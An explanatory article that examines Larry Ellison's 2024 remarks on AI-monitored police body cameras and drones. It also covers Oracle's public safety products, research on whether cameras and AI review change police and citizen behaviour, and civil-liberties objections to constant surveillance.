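# Larry Ellison's 2024 remarks on AI surveillance and the reaction to them

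## What Ellison said and what Oracle sells

On 12 September 2024 Larry Ellison, co-founder, chairman and chief technology officer of the American software company Oracle, told a meeting of financial analysts that artificial intelligence would watch video from police body cameras, patrol cars, schools and drones, and would alert the authorities when it found a problem. Ellison said the police would then be "on their best behavior", and so would citizens. Within days journalists had reported the remark about citizens. Critics took it as a frank statement of how a leading technology executive wanted to use AI, and writers were still quoting it long afterwards.

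Oracle makes database software and business applications, and it rents out computing power from its data centres (cloud computing). Ellison had stepped down as chief executive in 2014, and Safra Catz held the post at the time of the meeting. The company was then presenting itself as a good place to build and run AI. Two days before the meeting, at Oracle's CloudWorld conference, Ellison had welcomed the head of Amazon Web Services, until then a fierce competitor, onto the stage as a partner (Tsidulko, 2024, *Oracle CloudWorld keynote*). Oracle held the analyst meeting at the same conference and webcast it to investors (Oracle, 2024). The replay page lists sessions on cloud infrastructure, databases, applications, customers' use of AI and the company's finances, then 19 minutes of questions to Catz and 74 minutes of questions to Ellison. Financial analysts advise investors on whether a share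 is worth buying, so the listeners wanted to know where Oracle's growth would come from. Ellison was promoting Oracle's business to them and had no bill or public policy to defend.

Oracle posted the video without a transcript, and the question Ellison was answering is not recorded in the press accounts. According to Blaze Media's *Tech titan Larry Ellison teases AI-powered surveillance state*, he had been talking about health and education before he turned to the police. Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Nebraska who reviewed the session in Police1's *AI in policing*, describes a long pitch for Oracle's cloud, automation and networks of connected devices. *Oracle’s Chairman is very, very excited to invent the Torment Nexus*, in the trade magazine Interface, called the surveillance passage clearly unscripted. That seems right, since his sentences double back and some of his figures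 are guesses.

### The proposal, step by step

The longest published excerpt is in 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*, which came with a four-minute, 39-second recording. It begins with Ellison saying that Oracle could "absolutely lock down schools" by using AI cameras to immediately recognise anyone who did not belong on campus.

This relies on video analytics, software that examines live or stored video and raises alerts or answers searches. The software usually scores each frame for how likely it is to contain the target, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but produces more false alarms. Newer systems use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, so an operator can ask in ordinary language what a video shows. Intruders are hard to search for because they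 have no common appearance. The software must either recognise everyone entitled to be there or rely on rough signs, such as an adult in a corridor at an odd hour, and Ellison did not say which approach he had in mind.

Ellison then turned to body-worn cameras. A conventional one is a small, outward-facing unit on the officer's chest. The officer switches it on for an incident and docks it at the end of the shift to copy the video to the department's storage. Ellison said Oracle had "completely redesigned" the device as two lenses on a vest, connected to the smartphone that the officer already wears. He put the price at $70, against $7,000 for a normal camera, though he prefaced the larger figure with "I don't know". Even if that figure is right, the comparison understates the price of Oracle's system, because the $70 covers the lenses but not the phone they need. Under Oracle's contract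 terms of October 2025, the company supplies a camera and a SIM card, and the police agency has to provide the phone (Oracle, 2025).

The new camera would also record continuously. An officer who wanted two minutes for the bathroom, or an hour for lunch with friends, would ask Oracle aloud for privacy, and Oracle would agree to turn the camera off. "The truth is, we don't really turn it off," Ellison told the analysts. It would keep recording, but nobody could view that footage without a court order. Blaze Media transcribed the same passage independently. The two versions differ over a garbled phrase about the judge, but in both the camera never stops recording and a court can give access to the footage.

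Ellison did not explain whether Oracle or the police department would hold the sealed video, how long it would be kept, or who could apply for the court order (a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a citizen with a complaint). A harder question his remarks leave open is whether AI would monitor the sealed video. He said, "We won't listen in, unless there's a court order," and then that the video goes back to headquarters, where "AI is constantly monitoring video". If the monitoring covers the sealed minutes, software examines the officer's lunch as it happens, and the court order controls only whether a person may look too. If it skips them, any officer can suspend live supervision by asking for a bathroom break, and the recording helps only afterwards, if someone already has grounds to go to a judge.

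Ellison then brought up the fatal beating of a man by five police officers in Memphis, and said it could not happen under his system because "it'd be on TV at headquarters". The police "would be on their best behavior", he said, because Oracle's system would constantly watch and record. Citizens "will be on their best behavior" too, "because we're constantly recording and reporting everything that's going on". He called the result "unimpeachable" and mentioned that the cars have cameras too. He then returned to the Memphis case and corrected his suggestion that people would be watching on a television. He said software would do the watching and would notify the chief, the sheriff or whoever else had to take control. He added that "every police officer is going to be supervised at all times".

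Ellison was proposing that AI review police video. Cheap cameras make it possible to record everything, but recording officers doesn't amount to supervising them unless a person or a machine watches the video. A hundred officers on eight-hour shifts produce 800 hours of it a day, and no department can pay people to watch it all.

Finally, he said that drones reach a scene faster than patrol cars and can follow fleeing drivers, so the police don't need high-speed chases. A drone might also spot a forest fire, then fly lower to look for a person near the heat, who he said would be either a careless camper or an arsonist. He said all of this would happen "autonomously with AI".

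### Three activities in one answer

Ellison spoke as if all this were a single service. His examples belong to three different activities, and the case for each is different.

A police department that supervises its officers is an employer watching its own staff while they use powers granted by the state. The officers are on duty, their names are known, and they can learn the terms before they take the job. An investigation starts from a reason to look at one person or event, such as a car that fails to stop. In mass surveillance, the authorities monitor a whole population or public space without prior suspicion of anyone in it, hoping to find the few people or acts that matter.

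The alarm for a beating in Memphis counts as supervision, and a drone following a fleeing car counts as investigation. The school cameras are mass surveillance on a small scale, since the software has to check several hundred innocent pupils to find one trespasser. The fire drone changes category during its flight, because it first patrols a forest where nobody is under suspicion and then, once it detects heat, searches for a culprit.

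The sentence about citizens is harder to interpret, and much of the later dispute depends on how it is read. On a narrow reading, Ellison meant people who are dealing with the police. The sentence follows one about officers, and just after it he remarked, "I think we have a squad car someplace", so the cars with cameras were probably police cars. A driver who knows that the officer at the window is recording may well keep his temper. On a broad reading, he meant the general public, watched by every connected camera. The phrase "everything that's going on" fits that reading better, as do the schools and the drones. Given the neighbouring sentences, the narrow reading is probably what he meant. It is less reassuring than it may seem, because if every officer and patrol car carries a camera that never stops recording, "people near the police" includes most people who walk through a town centre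 on a busy day.

The body-worn camera shows why the three are so difficult to separate in practice. It exists largely to hold officers to account, but it faces outward, so it shows the officer wearing it least. It records the driver, the witness, the woman who called for help, the passers-by and the inside of people's homes. No department can use it to supervise the officer without recording the public. Always-on recording adds the officer's colleagues and friends at lunch, who have not asked to be recorded and may not know that the camera is running. Lukens raises the related case of a member of the public asking an officer to switch the camera off, which many departments allow. Under Ellison's scheme, the officer would say yes and the recording would continue.

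The same cameras can therefore be used to monitor police or the public, depending on what the software searches for, who receives the alert, how long the video is kept and who may search it later. One department could set its software to look only for force by officers, delete uneventful footage after a few days and forbid searches for faces, while another could use the same cameras to look for wanted people in every crowd its officers walk through. In the published excerpts, Ellison proposed only one rule of this kind, requiring a court order to see footage of an officer's private moments. He proposed no similar rule for the citizens in the rest of the footage.

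### How the press quoted him

Ellison did say the sentence about citizens, which 404 Media, Blaze Media, Interface and others printed with trivial differences. Many readers never saw the sentence before it.

The first report, Business Insider's *Billionaire Larry Ellison says a vast AI-fueled surveillance system can ensure* (2024), omitted the line about the police being on their best behaviour. It also merged two passages into a single quotation, putting the constant supervision of officers first and the good behaviour of citizens second, as if it were the conclusion. In the 404 Media excerpt, the passage about citizens comes first, and several sentences separate the two. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, also led with the citizens, but reported further down that officers would be constantly watched too. Hetzner asked Oracle to clarify the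 remark and got no reply. *Oracle's Larry Ellison Advocates AI-Powered Mass Surveillance* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, leaves out the police. Its machine-written summary describes Ellison as calling for surveillance "to ensure optimal citizen behavior", a phrase that appears in none of the transcriptions.

Including Ellison's comments about the police changes the emphasis considerably, because his main example was police brutality and his main promise was that chiefs would hear of it at once. He still said that citizens would be on their best behavior too, a claim that the Memphis case did not prompt and that he did not qualify.

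Xataka On's *Larry Ellison Believes That ‘Big Brother’ and Mass Video Surveillance With AI* and Business Insider also added doorbell cameras to the devices that AI would watch. Both mentioned them in their own words rather than in a quotation, and the 404 Media excerpt doesn't include them, though Ellison may have mentioned them elsewhere in the 74-minute session. The addition matters because a police force owns its body cameras, while a doorbell camera belongs to a householder and films the street all day. With doorbells on the list, the broad reading of "citizens" is almost unavoidable.

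The oddest change came later, when TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* presented the sentence as "a dire warning on the erosion of privacy" and described Ellison as "clearly concerned", although he was recommending the surveillance. Interface reports that he closed the subject by saying there were many opportunities to "exploit AI" and that "the world is going to be a better place" for taking them.

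### The product behind the speech

Ellison described much of this in the present tense, and Oracle did have products to sell. On 3 November 2022 it launched a set of products for police, sheriffs, fire and ambulance services, now called the Public Safety Suite (Oracle, 2022). Most of it is office software: a dispatch system for emergency calls, a records system for crime reports and evidence, and a system for running a jail. Oracle also offered an app for officers' phones, a tablet for the car, a roof bar of cameras with a 300-degree view and a licence-plate reader, and a body-worn camera that can start by itself when a dispatcher sends the officer to a call. A colleague at the command centre could watch the live video and give advice. Oracle emphasised that this human colleague would make the officer at the scene feel less alone.

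Ellison had already promoted the hardware at CloudWorld in 2023, where he showed a concept for a police car based on Tesla's Cybertruck, according to The National's *Oracle-powered Tesla Cybertruck police vehicle among Larry Ellison's visions for future* (2023). That October, Oracle (2023) said that several departments in California, Colorado, Minnesota and Texas had chosen the suite.

The deployments that Oracle has described in detail are small and rural. In Archuleta County, Colorado, the police, sheriff, fire and ambulance services began using Oracle's system in March 2024, six months before the speech. Oracle (2025) reports that the services can see where each other's crews are across 2,000 square miles, and that booking a prisoner can take 15 minutes instead of 45 or more. Oracle does not mention body cameras in that announcement. Wright County, Minnesota, which had no body cameras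 before, did adopt Oracle's. On 20 October 2025, Oracle (2025) announced that 70% of the sheriff's 176 sworn staff were using them and that the rest would follow within two weeks. This was thirteen months after Ellison told analysts that Oracle sends the video to headquarters for AI to monitor, yet the customer that Oracle chose to advertise could only upload recordings from the field, not send live video to its command centre. Live streaming was planned for after the next phase of the project.

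By then, Oracle's new camera came close to the always-on recording that Ellison had described. Police1 reports that it records continuously in the background and stores the video on the device. Oracle's product manager explained that if an officer forgets to press the button, the agency can recover up to five days of video through a secure portal. This addresses a weakness of ordinary body cameras, which miss whatever happens before someone switches them on. However, the article doesn't mention a court order, the safeguard Ellison had offered for the minutes an officer thought were private. Whether a department can open video of a bathroom break in the same way as video of a traffic stop would depend on its settings and rules.

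Oracle's descriptions of its products do not mention automatic detection of misconduct, which was central to Ellison's Memphis example. The contract entry for the camera covers two functions: recording encounters between officers and the public, and letting a team member elsewhere see the scene and offer guidance. In October 2025, Oracle announced new AI features for the suite (Oracle, 2025). An officer can check a licence plate by voice or dictate a report, and a manager can ask in plain English for a chart of last month's incidents. There are also alarms, but they alert the officer when a records check on a person or vehicle turns up a safety warning or a revoked registration, whereas the software Ellison described warned the chief about the officer.

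Oracle has also built connections to other companies' equipment. The contents list of its 2025 contract terms includes interfaces to Flock Safety's camera network, best known for reading licence plates, as well as to drone cameras, Motorola's Avigilon security cameras and ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that listens for gunfire. The list is weak evidence of use, since Oracle marks some interfaces in the same document as unfinished and not yet for sale. But an undated conference abstract, IoT Practitioner's *How real-time communications improve public safety outcomes and police transparency*, also describes an Oracle platform that combines drone feeds, body-camera streams and security cameras, with school safety among its uses. These links fit the broad reading of Ellison's sentence about citizens better than the body camera does, because a fixed camera on a public road does not supervise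 officers.

In an October 2025 keynote, Ellison again described drones that detect wildfires and track vehicles, Tech Observer reported. Oracle was still selling the suite in 2026, and its marketing guide for governments addressed public safety agencies among other customers (Oracle, 2026). In June 2026, Oracle offered body-worn and vehicle cameras, live transcription of their audio, and data to help predict "if, where, when, and how crimes take place" on its product page, *Public Safety*. It urged police forces to prevent crime instead of reacting to it, and promised greater transparency. The page still did not mention software that reports an officer to the chief.

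## Does constant AI monitoring make people behave better?

Ellison's promise about good behaviour depends on an argument that he never set out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Cameras record misconduct as it happens.
2. AI recognises the misconduct in time.
3. The alert reaches someone who acts on it.
4. People know all this and restrain themselves.

The fourth premise describes deterrence, in which a person avoids an act because of the expected chance and consequences of getting caught. Because deterrence depends on what people believe, a dummy camera can deter a thief, but even a flawless system deters no one if nobody has heard of it. An alarm that cuts short a beating by an officer helps the victim even if it doesn't deter other officers.

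### Recording

Police forces bought body-worn cameras years before software could analyse the video, so most of the evidence is about recording without AI analysis. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports the largest randomised trial of the cameras at the time. The researchers worked with the police in Washington, DC, to randomly assign cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers, then followed both groups through police records for at least seven months. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

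The conduct of officers with and without cameras did not clearly differ. Per 1,000 officers per year, the camera group had 74 more uses of force (standard error 87), 57 more complaints (41) and 128 fewer arrests for disorderly conduct (277). The standard error indicates how far chance alone could move an estimate. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error, as all three are here, could easily be noise. For uses of force, the plausible range runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more.

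One possible explanation for the lack of effect is that about a third of calls drew officers from both groups, so some officers without cameras worked in view of a colleague's. But if this had made everyone more careful, use of force and complaints should have changed in both groups when the cameras arrived, and they changed in neither. Another possible explanation is that officers were already more careful because bystanders could film them on their phones. But Yokum and colleagues also found no effect after dark, when fewer other cameras are around.

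*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) pooled 30 studies. Complaints against officers with cameras fell by 16.6% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 30%). That could mean better policing, or that people drop complaints once they know there is a video. Use of force fell by 6.8%, but the interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise, so the review does not settle whether cameras reduce force.

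Some of the trials behind such averages do support Ellison's view. The first covered nearly 1,000 shifts, and officers had to keep their cameras on for almost every encounter with the public, Police1 reports. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports that force was roughly half as likely on the shifts with cameras. Lum and colleagues also found signs that cameras reduce force more where departments give officers little choice about when to record, which supports Ellison's case for an always-on camera. The Washington result weakens that case somewhat, because officers there had to start recording as soon as they took a call and nearly always did.

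The body camera trials don't refute Ellison, because hardly anyone watched the video. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that police departments and outsiders together review 5% of footage or less. An officer who knows this has little reason to fear the camera. Still, Lukens, the former police chief, gave a fair warning in Police1 against assuming that constant monitoring will succeed where cameras did not.

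Fixed public cameras offer a comparison because staff watch the screens in some schemes. Eric Piza and co-authors (2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras, compared with areas without them. The effect was greatest in car parks. It was also greater where staff actively monitored the cameras and where the authorities took other measures at the same time, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. This partly supports Ellison's view that watching people adds to the effect of recording them. However, a town that pays people to watch its cameras may also send more patrols. The findings also may not apply to acts such as losing one's temper during an arrest, which is usually less deliberate than stealing from a parked car.

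### Recognition

Ellison said that AI would look at the video and object, "you can't do this". In November 2026, Mustafa and Husain published a test of a similar task. They had four systems list the events in 27 body-camera recordings from 16 UK police forces, 118 minutes in all, using 16 event types such as handcuffing, restraint and Taser use. Three systems were built on general AI models that take in video and sound together, and the fourth was the researchers' own combination of tools.

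That combination did best, with an F1 score of 63.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came close at 60.6. F1 balances the share of real events that a system finds against the share of its reports that are correct. Of the events the combination reported, 13.6% lacked adequate support in the recording, compared with 29.5% for the weakest system. The combination also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as a member of the public instead of an officer. Scores fell to between 37.8 and 49.7 on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, which are likely during a violent arrest.

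The sample is small and came mostly from news outlets, which publish dramatic incidents, so the results give little idea of how often such software would raise an alarm during a routine eight-hour patrol. Newer models may also do better. More fundamentally, nobody scored the systems on telling lawful force from unlawful force. Officers are allowed to restrain people, and a justified struggle can look like an assault, especially when the camera is pressed against someone's coat. Even if software reliably spotted "restraint", a person would still have to decide whether the chief needs to know.

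Tests on fixed surveillance cameras suggest that software detects abnormal events much better when told what to look for. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) found that general models given no examples were usually right when they raised an alarm but missed most abnormal events. When the researchers named the kinds of event to look for, the best F1 score on one set of campus videos rose from 0.09 to 0.64 (where 1 is perfect), though missed events remained the main weakness. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models further on the task and judged them dependable on short clips.

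Older detection methods learn what is normal in one place and flag departures from it, but they work poorly in other places. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) trained such detectors on one scene and found that they did no better than chance on another. At a setting that caught 90% of abnormal frames, they produced a median of about 32,000 false alarms an hour. That figure counts every frame separately, at ten frames a second, and a practical system would merge most of these alarms. The failure in new scenes matters more, because a body camera enters a new scene every few minutes.

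Sorting video after the event is easier than raising live alarms. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research reports that, in research on New York police recordings, AI models distinguished lower-level encounters from stops that legally require reasonable suspicion with about 72% to 91% accuracy. An oversight team could use this sorting to decide what to watch first, and a mistake would waste a few minutes. A live alarm has to be much more accurate, because serious misconduct is rare and even a small error rate over many hours of video would produce many false alarms.

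In an invented example, a department's 1,000 officers record 8,000 hours of video a day, one serious incident happens every ten days on average, and the software catches 90% of these incidents. It therefore raises an average of 0.09 true alerts a day. The share of alerts that are real is 0.09 divided by the sum of 0.09 and the number of false alarms a day.

| One false alarm every | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
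|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 80 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 8 | about 1% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.8 | about 10% |
| 89,000 hours | 0.09 | about 50% |

With one false alarm per 100 hours of video, the system would still send an alert every 18 minutes, and nearly 900 of them would be false for each real one. A small team could check 80 clips a day if it didn't have to do so immediately. But Ellison promised that the chief would be notified immediately, and a chief who got 80 calls a day would soon stop answering. For half the alerts to be real, the software could make only one false alarm in about ten years of continuous video. The department could get there by raising the alarm threshold, but the software already misses one incident in ten and would then miss more.

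### Response: the Memphis case

Ellison's own example was the killing of Tyre Nichols. On 7 January 2023, police in Memphis, Tennessee, stopped Nichols, a 29-year-old Black man, in his car. He ran, and when officers caught him they punched him, kicked him and hit him with a baton for about three minutes. He died three days later. The city later released four videos. Three came from body cameras, and the fourth, from a police camera on a pole, gave the clearest view of the beating.

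The first premise held in Memphis, yet officers still fatally beat Nichols while wearing cameras, under a police camera on a public street. Ellison could reply that this is his point, because recording without supervision is too weak. Pole cameras like that one send video to a police monitoring room, so someone could have seen the attack live, but it is unclear whether anyone was watching. An alarm would have provided the missing supervision if nobody was, but if somebody was, the failure lay in the response, and software that alerted the same room might have changed nothing.

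Mustafa and Husain fed video to their systems in two-minute blocks, and the systems took 24 to 39 seconds to process each minute of it. At that speed, an alert about a blow at the start of a block would arrive roughly three minutes later, when the Memphis beating was nearly over. Mustafa and Husain did not design the systems for live use, and shorter blocks would produce faster alerts. But a person would still have to open the alert, judge it and radio the officers, who would then have to obey. Several colleagues were already at the scene and did not stop the beating.

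An alert might have done more good after the beating. Nichols waited more than 20 minutes for medical care, and in that time a supervisor who had seen the video could have sent an ambulance and taken charge. The alert would also have brought the footage to the chief before the officers had written their reports. These benefits are real, but they fall well short of Ellison's claim that the killing "can't happen" under his system.

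Hetzner also cites a September 2024 case in which a Miami-Dade officer used excessive force on the American football player Tyreek Hill while colleagues' body cameras were filming. The department suspended the officer. Cases like these show that cameras don't prevent all brutality, but they can't show whether cameras prevent some of it, because there is no footage of violence that an officer decided against.

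### Restraint

Randomised trials of Truleo, an American program that reviews body-camera recordings, come closest to testing whether officers behave better when software checks everything they do. After an officer docks the camera at the end of a shift, Truleo transcribes the sound and labels what people said, but it does not analyse the video. Under the scoring rules described by Watts and colleagues, an encounter is "highly professional" if the officer speaks at least 25 words before taking official action, uses no impolite language, and neither uses nor threatens force. It is "substandard" if the officer was impolite and a supervisor confirms that this broke the department's rules.

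*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports trials in two large American agencies, with plans registered in advance. In the Aurora, Colorado, police department, which was under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform), substandard encounters fell significantly. Profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. In the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina, highly professional encounters became more frequent, and Truleo puts the increase at 82%.

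Two smaller trials in Arizona, with 35 officers in Apache Junction and 55 in Casa Grande, gave weaker results. According to *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, officers whose encounters Truleo reported to them and their sergeants scored somewhat better than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses of the two departments together, but that finding was sensitive to corrections for the number of outcomes tested (testing more outcomes makes a chance finding more likely). In Casa Grande, the program also sent congratulatory emails to officers in both groups, which may have hidden part of its effect.

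These results are the best evidence for Ellison, and they are better than the evidence for cameras alone. But in most of them, Truleo's own rules define good conduct. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports that some officers told the researchers they were deliberately playing to the rules. Ian Adams, who led the Aurora and Richland study, wondered whether that matters if the officer does what he is supposed to do. It probably doesn't matter for politeness, since a driver benefits from a civil explanation whatever the officer's motive. It matters more when an officer can score well while behaving badly, for example by reciting 25 courteous words and then carrying out an unjustified search. The fall in force in Apache Junction is valuable because it does not depend on Truleo's idea of professionalism, but it comes from the smallest trial.

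The trials also measured common, minor behaviour. Killings like the one in Memphis are far too rare for a six-month trial with a few hundred officers to show whether monitoring prevents them. An officer who swears out of habit may learn to stop after a few reports, but an enraged officer may not think of the software. Fear of an alarm was also not the only influence on officers, since Truleo sends praise too, and its co-founder compares officers reviewing their footage to athletes watching last night's game.

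Deterrence also requires that officers know about the monitoring and expect consequences. In Seattle, the police union learned from news reports that the department was trying Truleo, and the department cancelled the contract in early 2023. Aurora let its contract expire despite the results. 404 Media notes that many officers filmed committing brutality have not faced severe consequences. Officers will also learn if their department ignores the alerts.

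### From officers to citizens

Ellison used the same reasoning for citizens, but almost nothing in the Truleo trials applies to them. Unlike a driver they stop, officers have an employer who reviews the footage, a sergeant who sees the score, a career to protect and a daily chance to improve. Truleo also flags abusive language by members of the public, according to NHPR, but the driver doesn't receive a report.

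Direct evidence on citizens is discouraging for Ellison. In the studies that Lum and colleagues pooled, assaults and resistance against officers were 15.9% higher with cameras, with an interval from a 4.9% fall to a 41.3% rise, which gives no sign that cameras calmed people down. *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers* (2016) combined ten trials and found that assaults rose. One suggested explanation is that officers who are too conscious of the camera hesitate to take control. Cameras also can't deter people who don't notice them, and when researchers asked, citizens more often than not could not remember whether the officer had worn one. Many people who meet the police are also drunk, frightened or in distress, which makes it harder for them to weigh the risks.

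Researchers have begun to test the question outside policing. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors* describes a randomised trial of whether cameras worn by transport staff make passengers less aggressive, but the trial has no results yet. For now, the best support for Ellison's claim about citizens is the modest fall in crime around public cameras, which is greatest in car parks.

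"Best behavior" also covers more than obeying the law. A thief fears a camera because it could lead to arrest, but someone who is merely rude or lingers in a doorway has broken no law and has nothing to fear from the footage. A police department knows which officer wore each camera it reviews, and it can discipline officers for conduct that would be legal for anyone else. To put the same pressure on the public, the authorities would have to identify the people in the video, decide which lawful acts count as bad behavior, and penalize those acts.

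## The objections to Ellison's proposal

Many of Ellison's critics were more worried that constant monitoring would work than that it would fail. The first complaints appeared within three days of the analyst meeting, and soon conservatives as well as technology journalists were objecting.

### The reaction

Business Insider first reported Ellison's remarks on 15 September 2024, describing him as speaking "gleefully" and calling the prospect a "surveillance dystopia". A clip of the remarks appeared on X the same day. On 16 September, Landymore's *Billionaire Drools That "Citizens Will Be on Their Best Behavior"*, an article for the technology site Futurism, suggested that Oracle wanted to be part of the "we" that would watch the citizens. Jason Koebler then went through the speech point by point in 404 Media, arguing that everything Ellison described already existed in some form, and that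 legal, privacy or accuracy problems had kept each technology from making people safer.

Conservative outlets were just as critical. On 17 September, PJ Media predicted that Ellison and other rich people would find a way to avoid the cameras, and doubted that the system would be constitutional. Blaze Media called it a "high-tech panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching.

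Some critics compared the plan to systems in China. Hetzner mentioned the country's social credit system, but the comparison is loose because that system relies largely on court and regulatory records, such as lists of people who have not paid their debts. PJ Media drew a closer comparison with "one person, one file", Chinese software that sorts surveillance data into a record for each individual.

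Oracle did not answer Hetzner's request to clarify Ellison's brief, unscripted remarks, and critics have returned to them several times. People shared the clip again in January 2025, when Ellison joined President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. Critics revisited the remarks in September 2025 because of Oracle's part in the deal for TikTok's American business. Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*, wrote that the deal gave the comments "fresh relevance", and Oracle again did not immediately respond. Popular Information's *Billionaire surveillance enthusiast set to acquire TikTok's US operations* called Ellison's enthusiasm self-serving, since a society built around central databases would bring Oracle more work.

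In June 2026, Peter Diamandis, founder of the Xprize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, wrote on X that "humans behave better when they're being watched". *Xprize founder Peter Diamandis says humans behave better when they are being watched* (Constantin, 2026) presented him as joining Ellison in a growing group of executives who hold this view. A month later, the conservative columnist Ned Ryun quoted Ellison in *Dystopian Progressive Future Cloaked in Bro Tech Speak (Surveillance)* (Ryun, 2026), an attack on Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras. Ryun added that Ellison "meant it as a selling point", which TechRadar had missed in its quote of the day.

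The September 2026 criticism followed a settlement between several states and Paramount, run by Ellison's son David, over its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. In *The Ellisons Could Make a Killing in Big Surveillance* (2026), Seth Stern, director of advocacy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, argued that the family could use its media companies to frighten Americans and then sell surveillance to the government as the remedy. In a newsletter that summer, the foundation had summarised an earlier article by Stern more cautiously, writing that this "may be" the real agenda. The motive Stern identifies is not evidence that the family has such a plan.

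These later articles responded to news about Ellison's growing influence or about another company's cameras, and they add little about how Oracle's police system would work. The most detailed objections come from two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which were discussing the technology in general. Neither group appears to have issued a statement on Ellison's speech. Readers of Ryun's column could think the EFF was responding to Ellison, because the column quotes the group's phrase "dystopian panopticon" immediately before his sentence about citizens, but the EFF was describing Nova, a Flock product that combines licence-plate records with other data.

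### Cheap monitoring removes an old limit

In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, asks readers to imagine police officers and guards on every block and in every shop, day and night, noting what people wear and who they are with. Nobody would pay for this, because almost nothing happens in most places, but Stanley argues that AI removes the obstacle of expense. He put the cost of analysing video with Google's Gemini model at roughly 10 cents an hour in March 2025.

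At $0.10 an hour, analysing the 8,760 hours that a camera records in a year would cost $876. Paying guards $20 an hour to watch the same footage would cost $8,760 per camera, ten times as much, even on the generous assumption that each guard could watch 20 screens attentively. A police department whose 1,000 officers record 8,000 hours a day could analyse all of it for $800 a day, or $292 per officer per year. These sums leave out cameras, data transmission, storage and the staff who answer the alarms, but they are small enough that a town could afford to monitor places where it would never post an officer.

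The EFF's Matthew Guariglia made a similar argument to a congressional subcommittee on 4 June 2026, saying that before smartphones, many protections "relied on the high cost of surveillance" (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). Following one person took a lot of work, so the police needed a good reason to do it. They also couldn't go back and follow someone through the previous month. With stored video and AI they can, even if they suspected no one when the cameras were recording. Stanley gives the example of searching a large archive for a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case.

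Ellison's defenders could answer that high costs also protected violent officers, who can expect nobody to watch their body-camera footage because departments review so little of it. Cheap analysis would let departments review more. His defenders could also argue that expense is a poor safeguard, since it never stopped the police from following the people they most wanted to follow, and that lawmakers could replace it with explicit rules on who may search video and why.

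This answer is partly persuasive, and both analysts do ask for rules. Stanley calls for "guardrails", while Guariglia wants enforceable limits on government spying and meaningful supervision by judges. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Guariglia argues that governments must adopt safeguards before they adopt powerful technologies, whereas Ellison was ready to sell the cameras and offered the public almost no safeguards.

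### Watching can discourage lawful conduct

Ellison's promise and the fear of a chilling effect both assume that people act differently when they are watched. If people restrain themselves because a camera might report them, they might also stay away from a demonstration, a mosque or a drug clinic. Most of them would not know what the software was set to flag, so it would be safest to avoid anything that might look odd.

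The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, which tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. In June 2013, partway through that period, the first reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored online communications. Views of the articles then fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on how the change is measured, although reading them was legal. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause, such as fading interest in the subject, but the fall was abrupt and came when the theory predicts.

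A 2023 study of China by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues examined technology closer to Ellison's cameras. They compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of protests. Good weather usually brings out more protesters, but the researchers found that it had less effect where the authorities had bought more of the software. Chinese protesters risk arrest, however, so the result may reflect fear of punishment or earlier police intervention as much as discomfort at being on camera. The study shows that such systems can help a government reduce protests, but it doesn't establish how Americans would respond to a sheriff's body cameras.

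Hetzner points out that Americans already film each other constantly and that a clip can get someone fired, which suggests that people can get used to cameras. Many people also fail to notice body cameras, but that weakens Ellison's claim about good behaviour as much as it weakens this objection. To get the benefit without the harm, a city would have to persuade people that the software reports assaults and ignores protests. It could publish the list of events that trigger an alert and let outsiders audit the searches. Some cities have not earned that trust, and Constantin mentions that cities have been covering cameras with bin bags.

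### Sealed footage still exists

Koebler objected in 404 Media that under Ellison's plan, Oracle and its AI would hold and analyse police video instead of a public department. He wrote that the promise not to listen to an officer's bathroom break without a court order means Oracle "is listening in". That goes slightly too far, since a company can store a recording without playing it. But once a recording exists, a court can order its release, and hackers or dishonest employees could get it without an order. An officer's lunch conversation with a friend could become evidence in a dispute that nobody foresaw when the camera recorded it.

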